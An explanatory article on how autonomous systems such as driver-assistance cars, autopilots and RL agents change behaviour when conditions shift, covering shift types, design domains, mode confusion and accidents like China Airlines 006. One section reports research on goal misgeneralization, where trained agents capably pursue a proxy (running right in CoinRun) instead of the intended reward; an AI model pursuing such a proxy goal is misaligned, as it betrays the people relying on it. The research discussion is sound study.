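# Unexpected behaviour changes in autonomous systems when operating conditions shift, and how to bound them

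## What is an unexpected behaviour change, and what does it mean to bound one?

Autonomous systems, such as driverless taxis, airliner autopilots, warehouse robots and programs that carry out office tasks for a user, act with little or no human supervision. Such a system can work well for years and then, when the weather, the hardware or the job changes, do something the people in charge did not expect. Sometimes this happens because a learned model receives unfamiliar data, and sometimes because a person has misunderstood a system that is working as designed. Bounding the behaviour means stating a limit on it, such as a maximum error rate or a region that a vehicle will not leave, along with the assumptions the limit depends on.

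Take a car that steers and brakes by camera alone and drives into fog at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a stationary lorry somewhere ahead in its lane. The distance it needs to stop has two parts. During the reaction time t the car still travels at its full speed v and covers v·t. Then it brakes. At a constant deceleration a the speed falls to zero in v/a seconds, the average speed over that time is v/2, and the car covers v²/(2a). Together:

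d = v·t + v²/(2a)

With a reaction time of 1 s and braking at 6 m/s², the stopping distance is 30 + 75 = 105 m. On a slippery road that allows only 3 m/s², it is 30 + 150 = 180 m. The formula assumes a level road. It also assumes that the brakes reach full force the moment the reaction time ends, so it slightly underestimates the stopping distance.

Fog changes what the cameras pick up. If the lorry becomes visible only at 60 m, the car travels 30 m before it starts braking and still hits the lorry at about 23 m/s. To stop within 60 m, it would have had to enter the fog at about 21 m/s. Ice instead changes how the car responds to the brakes. If the car can slow at only 3 m/s², the safe speed for the same 60 m falls to about 16 m/s.

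The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has nine crashes on file that resemble this one. They involved Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance system, and one was fatal (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). In the crashes investigators reviewed, FSD either did not detect ordinary conditions that impaired its view, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, a later update to the software that detects degraded vision might have made a difference in three of the nine. The defect remains an allegation, and NHTSA moved the case to a fuller engineering analysis in March 2026.

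### How conditions shift

A learned component of such a car is a model that takes an input x, such as a camera image, and produces an output y, such as "vehicle ahead" or "road clear". Its training examples come from some joint distribution p(x, y). Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions or data developers used to build and test a system and those it encounters in use. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes it as any change in that joint distribution. We can write p(x, y) as p(y|x)·p(x) or as p(x|y)·p(y), and the usual names for the kinds of shift depend on which factor changes.

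In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while p(y|x), the right answer for a given input, stays the same. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists more mundane causes, including blurred cameras, worn sensor mountings that vibrate, a software module that works in Celsius inside a system that assumes Fahrenheit, and more rain or fog than the designers allowed for.

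Fog usually goes under this heading too, but the definition hides the fact that, in dense fog, an empty road and a road with a lorry on it can produce the same grey image. Retraining can't recover information that isn't in the image, so the only good answer to such an input is "unknown", and the car has to slow down.

Label shift is the reverse case: the mix of outcomes p(y) changes while p(x|y), the appearance of each outcome, does not. Sinha and colleagues' example is a pedestrian detector that moves to a country with more pedestrians. This sounds harmless, since pedestrians look the same as before. But *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that p(y|x) may change along with p(y), and a small calculation shows how much. Suppose a blurry shape is twenty times as likely to appear when a pedestrian is present as when none is. If pedestrians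 appear in 1% of images, the shape is a pedestrian with probability 17%. If they appear in 10%, the probability is 69%. A detector with a threshold of 50% would rightly ignore the shape at home and wrongly ignore it abroad. Anyone who knows the new proportions can correct the output with Bayes' theorem. (Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with a class that turns up for the first time. That stretches the formula, because the old data contain no p(x|y) for such a class.)

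Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), the relationship between inputs and correct answers, so the same input can now have a different correct answer. If a city changed the legal meaning of its yellow kerb lines, the images would look the same, but some of the learned answers would be wrong. Authors differ on whether the term also requires p(x) to stay the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind for any method that learns from examples, because no learner can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relationship it learned.

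Ice is an example of this kind of shift, at least for one part of the car. A controller often contains a model that predicts the vehicle's next state from its present state and the command. If x is the present state and the command, and y is the next state, then the same x leads to a different y on ice. Sinha and colleagues describe a gradual version, in which a drone's actuators wear out and its learned model of its own motion becomes dangerously inaccurate. For systems that learn by trial and error, Hodge and colleagues distinguish shifts that alter only the observations, such as nightfall, from shifts that alter the dynamics of the environment, such as a change in tyre friction.

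However, the classification depends on what the engineers chose to measure. If the controller had a reliable friction reading among its inputs, ice would be one more region of x, perhaps a rare one, and the shift would be a covariate shift. Without that reading, it is a concept shift. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) finds that, under its assumptions, nobody can distinguish covariate shift from label shift from the data alone. Choosing a remedy that suits only one of them therefore requires outside knowledge of what has happened.

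### Outside the training data, inside the design domain

Developers of automated vehicles specify an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system should work, such as types of road, weather, speeds and places. An input can lie inside the ODD and still be out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike anything in the training data.

Hodge and colleagues picture this as nested regions. The outermost region, W, is everything the system could meet. W contains C, the ODD, and C contains M, the part of the ODD that the model has adequately learned. M has holes in it, which they label B. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign falls outside C. A rare European sign with only a handful of training images, too few for the model to learn it adequately, falls inside C but outside M. A sign that was in the data, but that the model failed to learn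 because its developers tuned the training for the best overall score, falls in B.

The rare European sign is a difficult case because it falls between M and the edge of C. The developer's safety argument covers all of C, so the guarantees still formally hold for the sign, but the model has little to support them. When the car leaves C, the guarantees lapse, and in principle everybody knows it. A runtime monitor, a component that checks inputs, internal states or outputs while the system operates, would not detect the problem with the sign if it compared only location, speed and weather with the ODD.

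In practice, the nesting is also imperfect, because a training set can include plenty of data from outside the ODD. A robotaxi that strays one street beyond its permitted area has left the ODD, but its model may still handle the camera images well. Whether the fog is inside or outside the ODD depends on the visibility limit the developer set.

### Modes, levels and handover

Behaviour can also change abruptly in systems with no learned model. Most automation has modes, states in which it follows a particular set of rules or goals, and it may switch between them without a command from the user. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe put such a case to airline pilots in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*. Air traffic control clears an aircraft to a new altitude, the pilot enters it, and the aircraft climbs. Just as the display begins to show that the autopilot is acquiring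 the target, control issues a new altitude below the aircraft's present height. The pilot enters this too, but the aircraft keeps climbing and does not level off. Without any malfunction, the autopilot had entered its altitude-capture mode, in which it does not respond to further inputs. The height at which it enters this mode varies with the aircraft's speed and climb, so pilots cannot memorise it. Of the 89 pilots who received this scenario, 44 gave only acceptable explanations and 37 gave no acceptable ones.

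An automation surprise is an action, or a failure to act, that the user did not expect from the automation. The harm it causes depends on what the user is supposed to be doing at the time. For road vehicles, the standard description of the user's role is the six levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

| Level | What the automation does while engaged | Who or what takes over when it cannot continue |
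|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving; it may warn or briefly intervene | The driver, who is driving throughout |
| 1 | Steering or speed control | The driver, who watches the road |
| 2 | Steering and speed control | The driver, who watches the road |
| 3 | All of the driving, within its ODD | A person who must be ready to respond to a request |
| 4 | All of the driving, within its ODD | The automation itself |
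| 5 | All of the driving, with no limit on the ODD | The automation itself |

SAE International is explicit that the levels describe the roles the design expects of the person and the machine, regardless of what either actually does. For example, a Level 2 car remains Level 2 even if its driver falls asleep. The level number is therefore no indication of how well a system drives.

A fallback is the response when the main controller should no longer be trusted. A person or a simpler controller takes over, or the vehicle stops. At Level 3 the fallback begins with a takeover request, the system's signal that a person must resume control. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* mentions a snowstorm as a reason for one. The handover is the transfer of control that follows the request, and the time budget is the time between the request and when the person must be in control.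 Under SAE International's *J3016* (2016), an earlier edition of the taxonomy, a Level 3 system is expected to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after its request. In five seconds at 30 m/s, a vehicle travels 150 m, more than twice the visible distance in the fog example.

When a vehicle with a Level 4 system cannot continue, the system has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, meaning a stable, stopped or otherwise safer state. Which state qualifies depends on where the vehicle is and what has failed. In *Minimal risk condition*, an entry by the British standards body BSI, a car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway might pull over to the hard shoulder and stop gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser range sensor) might halt on the spot. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026,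 according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Under the draft guidance to those rules, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should end up fully stopped with the parking brake on, but the guidance doesn't specify how it gets there.

A self-driving car's fallback needs separate triggers for malfunctions and bad driving conditions. Proposed rules from the California DMV (2025) define a system failure as a malfunction that keeps the automation from reliably performing its part of the driving. Fog in front of a working camera is not a malfunction, so a car that checks only for faults would keep driving into the fog.

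### Unexpected to whom?

A behaviour can be unexpected to the user, unexpected to the developer, or contrary to the specification, the written statement of what the system should do. Often a behaviour is unexpected in only some of these senses.

Suppose a Level 3 car enters a snowstorm and issues a takeover request, as designed, to a driver who did not know that the car could not drive itself in snow. The request surprises the driver but not the developer, and the car has met its specification. Better detection of shifts would not help this driver, who needs better information about the car's limits.

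Slow drift is harder to classify as unexpected. As the drone's actuators wear, each flight resembles the one before, so no single flight surprises the operator. The developer knew that actuators wear out but could not have predicted the day the learned model would become unsafe. Whether the drift has broken the specification depends on whether the specification sets a tolerance. If it includes a rule such as "stays within half a metre of the planned path", the first violation can be found in the logs. Without such a rule, the drift may have no identifiable beginning until the drone hits something.

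A system can also take a wrong action with high confidence when nothing looks amiss. On a clear day, a car passes the rare European sign, and the classifier assigns it the wrong meaning with a score near 100%. Sinha and colleagues note that classification networks are often confidently wrong on out-of-distribution data, so developers cannot rely on a low score to warn of an error. This behaviour surprises both the user and the developer, and it breaks the specification because the sign lies inside the operational design domain. They also note that a model can fail on rare inputs even when the data in use follow exactly the same distribution as the training data, so what seems to a passenger like a sudden change in behaviour may be a flaw the model had from the start.

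A system can also meet its specification while people get hurt. FSD is a supervised system, so the driver is formally responsible in fog. But NHTSA wrote to Tesla on 2 July that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's capabilities, or that they were responsible for intervening (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). Meeting the specification is a weak test if it leaves the hard cases to a driver who does not know they are responsible for them. The new UN rules set a broader test, requiring automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). Under that rule, a manufacturer will find it harder to excuse a failure by arguing that its specification did not cover the situation.

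### Four kinds of bound

Sinha and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to prove an autonomous system safe without restrictive assumptions, because engineers cannot list everything in the environment that affects a learned component. A bound is therefore only as reliable as its assumptions, which differ among the four common kinds of bound.

An error-rate bound caps the probability of a wrong output at a small number ε for inputs from a stated distribution. This probability is an average over the distribution, so it can change when the distribution does. For example, suppose a detector misses 0.1% of vehicles in clear air and 20% in fog, and fog makes up 0.5% of driving. Its overall miss rate is about 0.2%, which may look acceptable. In a week when half the driving is in fog, the rate rises to about 10%, even though the detector is the same. Even when the average holds, the bound doesn't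 identify which inputs will cause errors or limit how severe those errors are.

A bound on reachable states covers every run. It guarantees that the system never leaves a set S of positions and speeds, provided it starts in a stated region and disturbances such as wind or low friction stay within a stated range. Engineers often enforce the bound through runtime assurance, an architecture in which a trusted component overrides an untrusted controller before the vehicle leaves S. The bound does not guarantee that real disturbances will stay within the stated range, or that the system will correctly estimate its own state and detect what is around it. For example, a proof that a car stops within 105 m does not ensure safety on a road where it needs 180 m, or when its cameras fail to detect a lorry ahead.

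Limits on permitted actions are simpler because they only require checking the system's commands. They can cap a car's speed and steering rate, or stop a software agent from making payments without approval. They apply however strange the reasoning behind a command is. But permitted actions can still cause harm, and doing nothing is nearly always permitted. For example, a car can stay in its lane at the legal speed, within all these limits, and still hit a lorry because it doesn't brake.

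The last quantity to bound is response time, though a prompt response isn't necessarily a good one. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for four intervals: from when an obscured view begins until the system recognises it, from recognition until the system decides to carry on or disengage, from detection until the driver gets an alert, and from the alert until disengagement. A bound that covers only the later intervals can hold even in a crash where the system never recognised the fog, because those intervals never began.

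The stopping-distance formula connects these in the fog example. With its speed capped at 21 m/s, a reaction guaranteed within 1 s and braking assumed to be 6 m/s², the car stops in about 58 m, just inside the 60 m that its cameras cover. This bound on reachable states combines an action limit, a response-time limit and two assumptions about the world. It also requires a bound on error rate, because the detector must seldom miss a lorry at 60 m. On ice, the same car needs about 95 m to stop, even if it still meets the speed and reaction-time limits.

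## Why can a small change in conditions cause a large change in behaviour?

In the fog example, slightly less grip makes the stopping distance slightly longer. Other parts of an autonomous system behave the same way over a wide range of conditions until one more small change makes them behave quite differently. The University of Michigan's *It’s the Transitions…!* (2019), a summary of a project on shared control of steering, reports that breakdowns in aviation and other complex fields tend to happen at transition points and in unusual conditions rather than in routine operation.

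At least five mechanisms can produce such a jump, and a single accident can involve more than one.

### Thresholds and switching

Suppose a car follows the rule "drive at 30 m/s, but slow to 21 m/s if the estimated visibility is below 60 m". When the estimate falls from 61 m to 59 m, the fog is hardly any thicker, but the car slows by 30%. The developers intended this jump, because a system with two modes has to switch between them somewhere.

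When visibility stays near the 60 m threshold, fluctuations in the estimate can make the car switch rapidly between modes. Successive readings of 61, 58, 62 and 59 m would make it brake, accelerate and brake again. Engineers call this chattering. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for entering and leaving a mode. If the car slows down when visibility falls below 60 m but speeds up again only when it rises above 75 m, a fluctuation of a few metres can no longer switch it back and forth.

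Hysteresis doesn't remove the jump, though, and it makes the behaviour depend on past conditions. At a visibility of 70 m, a car that has just come out of dense fog drives at 21 m/s, while an identical car arriving from clear air drives at 30 m/s. Someone who knows only the present conditions can't predict which speed the car will drive at.

*In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a gap with the same effect in the flap controls of the ATR 72, a twin-propeller airliner. With the wing flaps extended to 15°, an alarm sounded above 185 knots. With the flaps retracted, a computer blocked their extension above 180 knots. At 183 knots, a crew could therefore leave the flaps extended but could not extend them again after retracting them.

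### Choosing the best-scoring plan

Many planners generate several possible manoeuvres, score each one and carry out the one with the highest score. For example, a car that comes up behind a stopped delivery van on a two-lane road can wait or overtake through the oncoming lane. Suppose waiting always scores 6.0, and overtaking scores one tenth of the estimated free gap in the oncoming lane, in metres.

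| Estimated gap | Score for waiting | Score for overtaking | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 m | 6.0 | 5.9 | Stays behind the van |
| 61 m | 6.0 | 6.1 | Pulls into the oncoming lane |

When the good options are very different from each other, a sensible planner has to switch abruptly between them. For example, a two-metre difference in the gap, which may be less than the sensor's error, can determine whether a car stays in its lane or moves into the oncoming one. Blending the two plans would not help, because a car halfway into the oncoming lane is worse off than one that follows either plan fully.

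The 60 m limit in this planner is the gap at which the two scores are equal, not a number that anyone wrote in. It moves whenever something else affects either score. If the score for waiting falls by 0.1 for every second behind the van, then after ten seconds the car will pull out for a gap of just over 50 m, although nothing on the road has changed. Engineers can list the thresholds they chose in a manual, but they can hardly list every point where the scores of hundreds of candidate plans cross.

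A planner can chatter too, and switching plans halfway past the van would be dangerous. Developers can reduce chatter by adding a bonus for the plan already in progress. With a bonus of 0.5, a car that has begun to overtake continues until the estimated gap drops below 55 m. A larger bonus makes the driving steadier, but the car takes longer to abandon a plan that was wrong from the start.

### Hidden compensation

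An autopilot or stabiliser works by cancelling disturbances, so it also removes the evidence of them. Suppose a disturbance pushes an aircraft with strength d, and the autopilot can push back with a strength of at most u_max. The push that remains is

r = max(0, d − u_max)

As long as d is below u_max, r is zero, so the aircraft flies as steadily when the autopilot is using 99% of its authority as when it is using 10%. Once d exceeds u_max, the aircraft starts to deviate from steady flight.

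This happened to China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747SP with 274 people on board, on 19 February 1985. At 41,000 feet over the Pacific, the outermost engine on the right lost thrust, and the imbalance tended to roll the aircraft to the right. The autopilot resisted with the ailerons and spoilers, the wing surfaces that control roll. It could not use the rudder, which pilots are trained to apply when an engine fails. The flight recorder data in the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) show how the control wheel and the aircraft's bank changed.

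| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | About 7° left | About 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | About 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At or near the limit | Wings level |
| 10:14:33 | About 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | About 20° left | 64° right |

Over the first 73 seconds in the table, the wheel deflection more than tripled while the bank changed by about one degree. In the last 52 seconds, the aircraft went from wings level to a bank of 64°. After the autopilot ran out of authority, it stayed engaged for about another minute, until the captain switched it off to lower the nose faster because he was worried about the falling airspeed. The aircraft then rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before he regained control. Two people suffered serious injuries.

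The NTSB named the captain's preoccupation with the engine problem and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It also concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. Apart from the airspeed, only the control wheel's position showed how the situation was getting worse, and the captain did not regularly check the wheel.

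The autopilot on American Eagle flight 4184 also suddenly stopped flying the aircraft before it crashed, but it had not gradually run out of control authority. On 31 October 1994, the ATR 72 was circling near Roselawn, Indiana, waiting to land at Chicago. It flew through supercooled drizzle, which is water that is still liquid below freezing point. Inflatable rubber boots along the front of the wings could break off ice that formed there, but the large drops also froze further back, forming a ridge behind the boots and in front of the ailerons.

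The crew had extended the flaps to 15°, which kept the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) close to zero. As the aircraft descended, it exceeded 185 knots, the flap alarm sounded and the crew retracted the flaps. The autopilot was holding a preset rate of descent, so it raised the nose to make up for the lost lift. The angle of attack passed 5°, and the airflow behind the ice ridge separated from the wing near the right aileron, reversing the force of the air on the aileron. About half a second after the ailerons began to move, they snapped to 13.4° out of a possible 14°.

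The autopilot disconnected, as it does automatically when the ailerons move faster than 3.6° per second. The aircraft rolled 77° to the right. The pilots had reduced the bank only to about 59° when the angle of attack rose above 5° again and the ailerons abruptly reversed a second time. All 68 people on board died. According to the NTSB, a pilot would have needed about 60 pounds of force on the wheel to keep the wings level when the ailerons first reversed.

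This accident involved a series of thresholds, with the autopilot compensating partway through. The autopilot raised the nose, which kept the descent steady but also took the wing past the angle at which the ailerons became unstable. US regulators later banned autopilot use in visible signs of severe icing for aircraft with similar controls and de-icing boots, because the autopilot may mask changes that a pilot would feel through the controls (FAA's *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212*).

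The conditions were also outside the ATR 72's icing certification, which covered drops up to 50 microns across. The drops near Roselawn were probably larger than 100 microns, and some may have reached 2,000. In a test after the crash, ice formed behind the working part of the boots with drops of only 57 microns, so the protection could begin to fail just beyond the certified range.

Investigators disagreed about how much of this the crew should have expected. The French accident investigation bureau, BEA (2022), maintains that the airline and its crews had been warned that the autopilot might disconnect and the aircraft might then roll in icing outside the certified conditions. The NTSB found that a 1989 message from the manufacturer could have given pilots the impression that ice only made the ailerons stiff. The message contained no warning that the ailerons could overpower the autopilot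 and swing to their limits. These findings are compatible, because a pilot may know that the autopilot could disconnect without knowing that pulling the nose up will set off the roll again.

### Compounding error

A learned controller can also create its own distribution shift. In imitation learning, developers record an expert driver and train a policy (a rule that assigns an action to each state) to copy the expert. The recordings contain only states the expert got into. If a slight steering error, a crosswind or a worn tyre puts the car half a metre closer to the kerb than the expert ever drove, the policy has no examples to copy. It is then more likely to make a mistake that takes the car still further from the recorded states.

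In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. Assume that a task takes T steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the policy departs from the expert's action with probability ε per step in the states the expert visits. The argument goes as follows:

1. The probability that the first mistake occurs at any particular step t is at most ε.
2. In the worst case the policy never recovers, so it pays the full cost of 1 at step t and at every later step, which makes T − t + 1 steps.
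3. Adding this up over all possible values of t gives an expected extra cost of at most ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.
4. This is never more than εT².

With ε = 0.0001 and T = 100, εT² is 1, so mistakes add at most the equivalent of one completely bad step per run on average. The exact sum in the third step is about 0.5. The bad steps are concentrated in a few runs. About 99 runs in 100 contain no mistake, and in the remaining run, a policy that never recovers performs badly for about 50 steps. A developer who watched a few dozen runs would probably conclude that the policy was flawless.

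In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Developers let the learned policy drive, record the states it reaches, ask the expert what they would have done in each one, add the answers to the training data and retrain. After several rounds, the data include the policy's typical mistakes and how to correct them. Under favourable assumptions, the extra cost then grows in proportion to εT, which is 0.01 in the example. Doubling the task length doubles εT to 0.02, while εT² quadruples to 4.

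DAgger's bound is a hundred times smaller in this comparison, but ε is the error rate in the expert's states for plain imitation and the error rate in the states the learned policies visit, which are often harder, for DAgger. The linear bound also contains a factor u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The figure of 0.01 assumes u = 1. On a mountain road where one bad turn of the wheel does as much harm as 50 bad steps, the bound rises to 0.5, which removes most of the advantage. Neither bound applies if the road surface or vehicle behaves differently from the one on which the developers measured the errors.

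### Learned proxies

The policy that drifts towards the kerb has lost its competence, but an agent can also keep its skills in new conditions and apply them to the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provided the first experimental demonstrations of this. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect a reward. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent earns little of that reward after a shift but still acts capably, as if it were trying to maximise a different one. Formally, its behaviour must be more probable, on average, under a model of agents that pursue some reward than under a model of arbitrary policies.

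Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of a computer-generated level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for getting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

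"Go right" is one interpretation of what the agent learned, but it might instead have learned to run towards a tall wall. Further experiments favoured "go right". Another of their tasks shows that a change in proportions can be enough to cause unexpected behaviour. An agent earned rewards for opening chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, and each chest required a key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys were worthless.

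Langosco and colleagues explain that this kind of failure requires two conditions. The training must be varied enough to produce skills that carry over, and a proxy must correlate with the reward in training but not afterwards. These conditions are common, but they do not make the failure inevitable. Whether the agent learns the proxy depends largely on whether it is easier to learn than the real goal.

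More varied training can help if it varies the right thing. Thousands of different CoinRun levels all had the coin by the right-hand wall, but placing it at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere. In a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, however, Langosco and colleagues had to enlarge the region containing the cheese considerably before the agent stopped relying on location.

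In *CoinRun* (2023), which describes a method for correcting the learned goal, a baseline agent still got the coin 55.5% of the time, and the ordinary trained agent beat it by only 3.63%. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. A success rate near 60% is therefore mostly luck, though it might look like partial understanding of the task.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the shift more exactly in theoretical terms. In a "proxy-distinguishing" shift, levels where the true goal and the proxy lead to different results make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels in use. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

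Suppose that following the proxy loses 10 points on every distinguishing level and none elsewhere. If α is 0.001, the average loss in training is 0.01 points, which may barely affect training. If β is 0.95, the average loss in use is 9.5 points, which is 950 times as large even though the agent is following the same policy.

The remedy in the title, minimax regret, replaces the average with the worst case. Regret is the difference between the best achievable score on a level and the agent's actual score, and training aims to make the largest regret as small as possible. By that measure, the faulty policy has a regret of 10 whether the distinguishing levels make up 0.1% of the training set or half of it. The training process must still be able to generate and find such levels. A program can move the coin in a game, but for a car on public roads, somebody first has to work out which features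 have always occurred together in the data.

### Which changes give advance signs?

When a system switches at a known threshold, an operator can see how close it is to switching if the display shows both the measurement and the limit. A planner can similarly report the difference between its two best scores. In the van example, a difference of 0.1 would show that the car is about to switch plans, but it would give no warning if fog hid the oncoming car and the planner calculated both scores for an empty road.

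A threshold can also move without the display showing it. The ATR 72 gave a stall warning at an angle of attack of 11.2° when its ice protection was on and its flaps were retracted. On flight 4184, ice had made the ailerons unstable at 5°, so they snapped over before the crew got any stall warning. The recorder showed small increases in drag about 24 and 6 minutes before the loss of control, probably because of ice. But in later tests, ice that formed with the flaps at 15° added much less drag than ice that formed with them retracted. The crew's flap setting therefore weakened one of the few early signs.

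Hidden compensation is easier to detect, because the correction grows while the result stays steady. On China Airlines 006, an alarm set to go off at a wheel deflection of 15° would have sounded by 10:13:10, half a minute before the autopilot reached its limit and 100 seconds before the captain disconnected it. Such an alarm would be less useful against the aileron reversal on flight 4184, which took less than a second.

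When errors compound, there may be no warning before the first mistake. After it, the car drifts away from the states in its training data. A monitor that measures this distance can respond only during the drift, and at a cliff edge, where behaviour changes abruptly, that may not be enough time.

A learned proxy gives the least warning. In training, the agent scores excellently because the proxy and the intended goal call for the same actions. In use, the agent moves as skilfully as before, and a monitor that compares images may not flag a coin in the middle of a level as unusual. Developers can expose the proxy by testing the agent where the two goals conflict, but they can design that test only if they already suspect which proxy the agent has learned.

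## Why do trained operators fail to anticipate the change?

The captain of China Airlines 006 was an experienced pilot, and the position of his control wheel showed that the autopilot was close to its limit, but the roll still surprised him. Researchers have tried to explain failures like this since about 1980, and they still disagree about how much is due to the operator's attention and how much to a machine that is hard to understand.

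### What automation leaves for people to do

In 1980, Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry asked whether designers should automate a cockpit task just because they could. They worried that pilots who mostly watched instruments would become complacent and lose their manual skills. Three years later, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge generalised the argument in "Ironies of Automation", which drew mainly on industrial plants.

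Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Vigilance studies had found that people's attention fades within about half an hour when they watch something that hardly ever changes. Taking over requires practice, which the operator no longer gets, and a sense of what the process has been doing for the past few minutes. An operator who controls the process by hand builds this sense all the time, but one who only monitors it has to build it in a hurry, usually in abnormal conditions. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may need the most operator training.

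Researchers now call this the out-of-the-loop problem. It explains why people cope badly when automation stops, but not why they misread automation that is working. In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings studied this misreading in airliners, whose autopilots had acquired dozens of modes. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) summarises the pattern from this research: the automation acts without a command immediately beforehand, the user's mental model of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

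### Running the machine and the mental model side by side

Mode confusion is a mismatch between the mode a machine is in and the mode its user thinks it is in. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a systematic way to search for such mismatches. The analyst writes down the machine's modes and transitions, does the same for the user's mental model, feeds both the same events and looks for combinations of modes that don't match.

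For example, a car might have two modes, Assist, in which it steers, and Manual, in which the driver steers. The driver switches between them with a button, but the car also switches to Manual when it can no longer detect the lane markings. The only sign of this is that a small icon disappears. The driver believes that only the button changes the mode.

| Event | Car's mode | Mode in the driver's mental model |
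|---|---|---|
| The trip begins | Manual | Manual |
| The driver presses the button | Assist | Assist |
| The lane markings fade | Manual | Assist |
| The driver presses the button to take over | Assist | Manual |

After the markings fade, nobody is steering. When the driver notices the drift and presses the button to correct it, the car starts steering again just as the driver does, so the error becomes the opposite one, with both steering. Without the hidden transition, the driver's mental model would always match the car's state. A chime that the driver hears and understands would make them match again. Separate "on" and "off" buttons would not prevent the mismatch, but pressing "off" would always end it.

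Bredereke, in *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, gives a precise definition. It treats the mental model as a specification and the machine, as the user perceives it, as an implementation that must satisfy it. A trace is a sequence of events, and a failure is a pair (s, X), meaning that after the trace s the machine may refuse all the events in the set X. There is no mode confusion if both of these hold for the safety-relevant behaviour:

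- traces(perceived machine) ⊆ traces(mental model)
- failures(perceived machine) ⊆ failures(mental model)

The trace condition rules out actions the user thinks are impossible, and the failure condition rules out refusals to do something the user counts on. In the example, the driver doesn't notice the fading markings, so the perceived trace is just one press of the button. After that trace, the real car may refuse to steer, but the car in the driver's mental model never does, which violates the failure condition.

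One weakness of the definition is that a user with no expectations can't be confused. If the driver's mental model is "the car might do anything", then anything the car does is consistent with it. The test must therefore also require that the mental model is good enough to drive with.

Bredereke applied the method to Rolland, an autonomous wheelchair that steers around obstacles. An interview supplied the mental model, the chair's C++ code supplied the real behaviour, and a program called a model checker compared the two in about 1,200 lines of formal description. Three kinds of cause emerged:

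- **Incorrect observation.** In a forward curve, the back of the chair swings out. If it is about to hit something behind the user's head, the chair changes course to avoid an obstacle the user can't see.
- **Incorrect knowledge.** A command to stop also straightens the wheels, which the user didn't know. This matters to someone who is trying to get round a tight corner.
- **Incorrect abstraction.** After passing an obstacle, the chair steers back to its old course unless the user has moved the joystick in the meantime. The user had simplified the joystick's earlier position out of the mental model.

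The model checker also proved that there were no other mode confusions, but the proof holds only for the mental model from the interview, and another user's mental model may have different gaps.

### How likely is a wrong belief?

*A Hidden Markov Framework to Capture Human–Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* adds probabilities to the comparison. The vehicle's mode is a hidden state, and the user's belief is an uncertain observation of it. a_ij is the probability that mode i gives way to mode j in the next time step, and b_ik is the probability that the user believes the mode is k when it is i. For each mode i, a_ij sums to 1 over all j, and b_ik sums to 1 over all k.

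The framework uses two terms from signal detection theory. In a miss, the user believes the automation is on when it is off, and so fails to act. In a false alarm, the user believes the automation is off when it is on, and so prepares for work it is already doing.

Suppose the car in the example drops from Assist to Manual with probability 0.02 per minute and returns to Assist with probability 0.18 per minute. In the long run, it spends 0.02/(0.02 + 0.18) = 10% of the time in Manual. If the driver wrongly believes Assist is on for 5% of the time spent in Manual, these misses take up 0.5% of the driving time, or an average of 18 seconds per hour.

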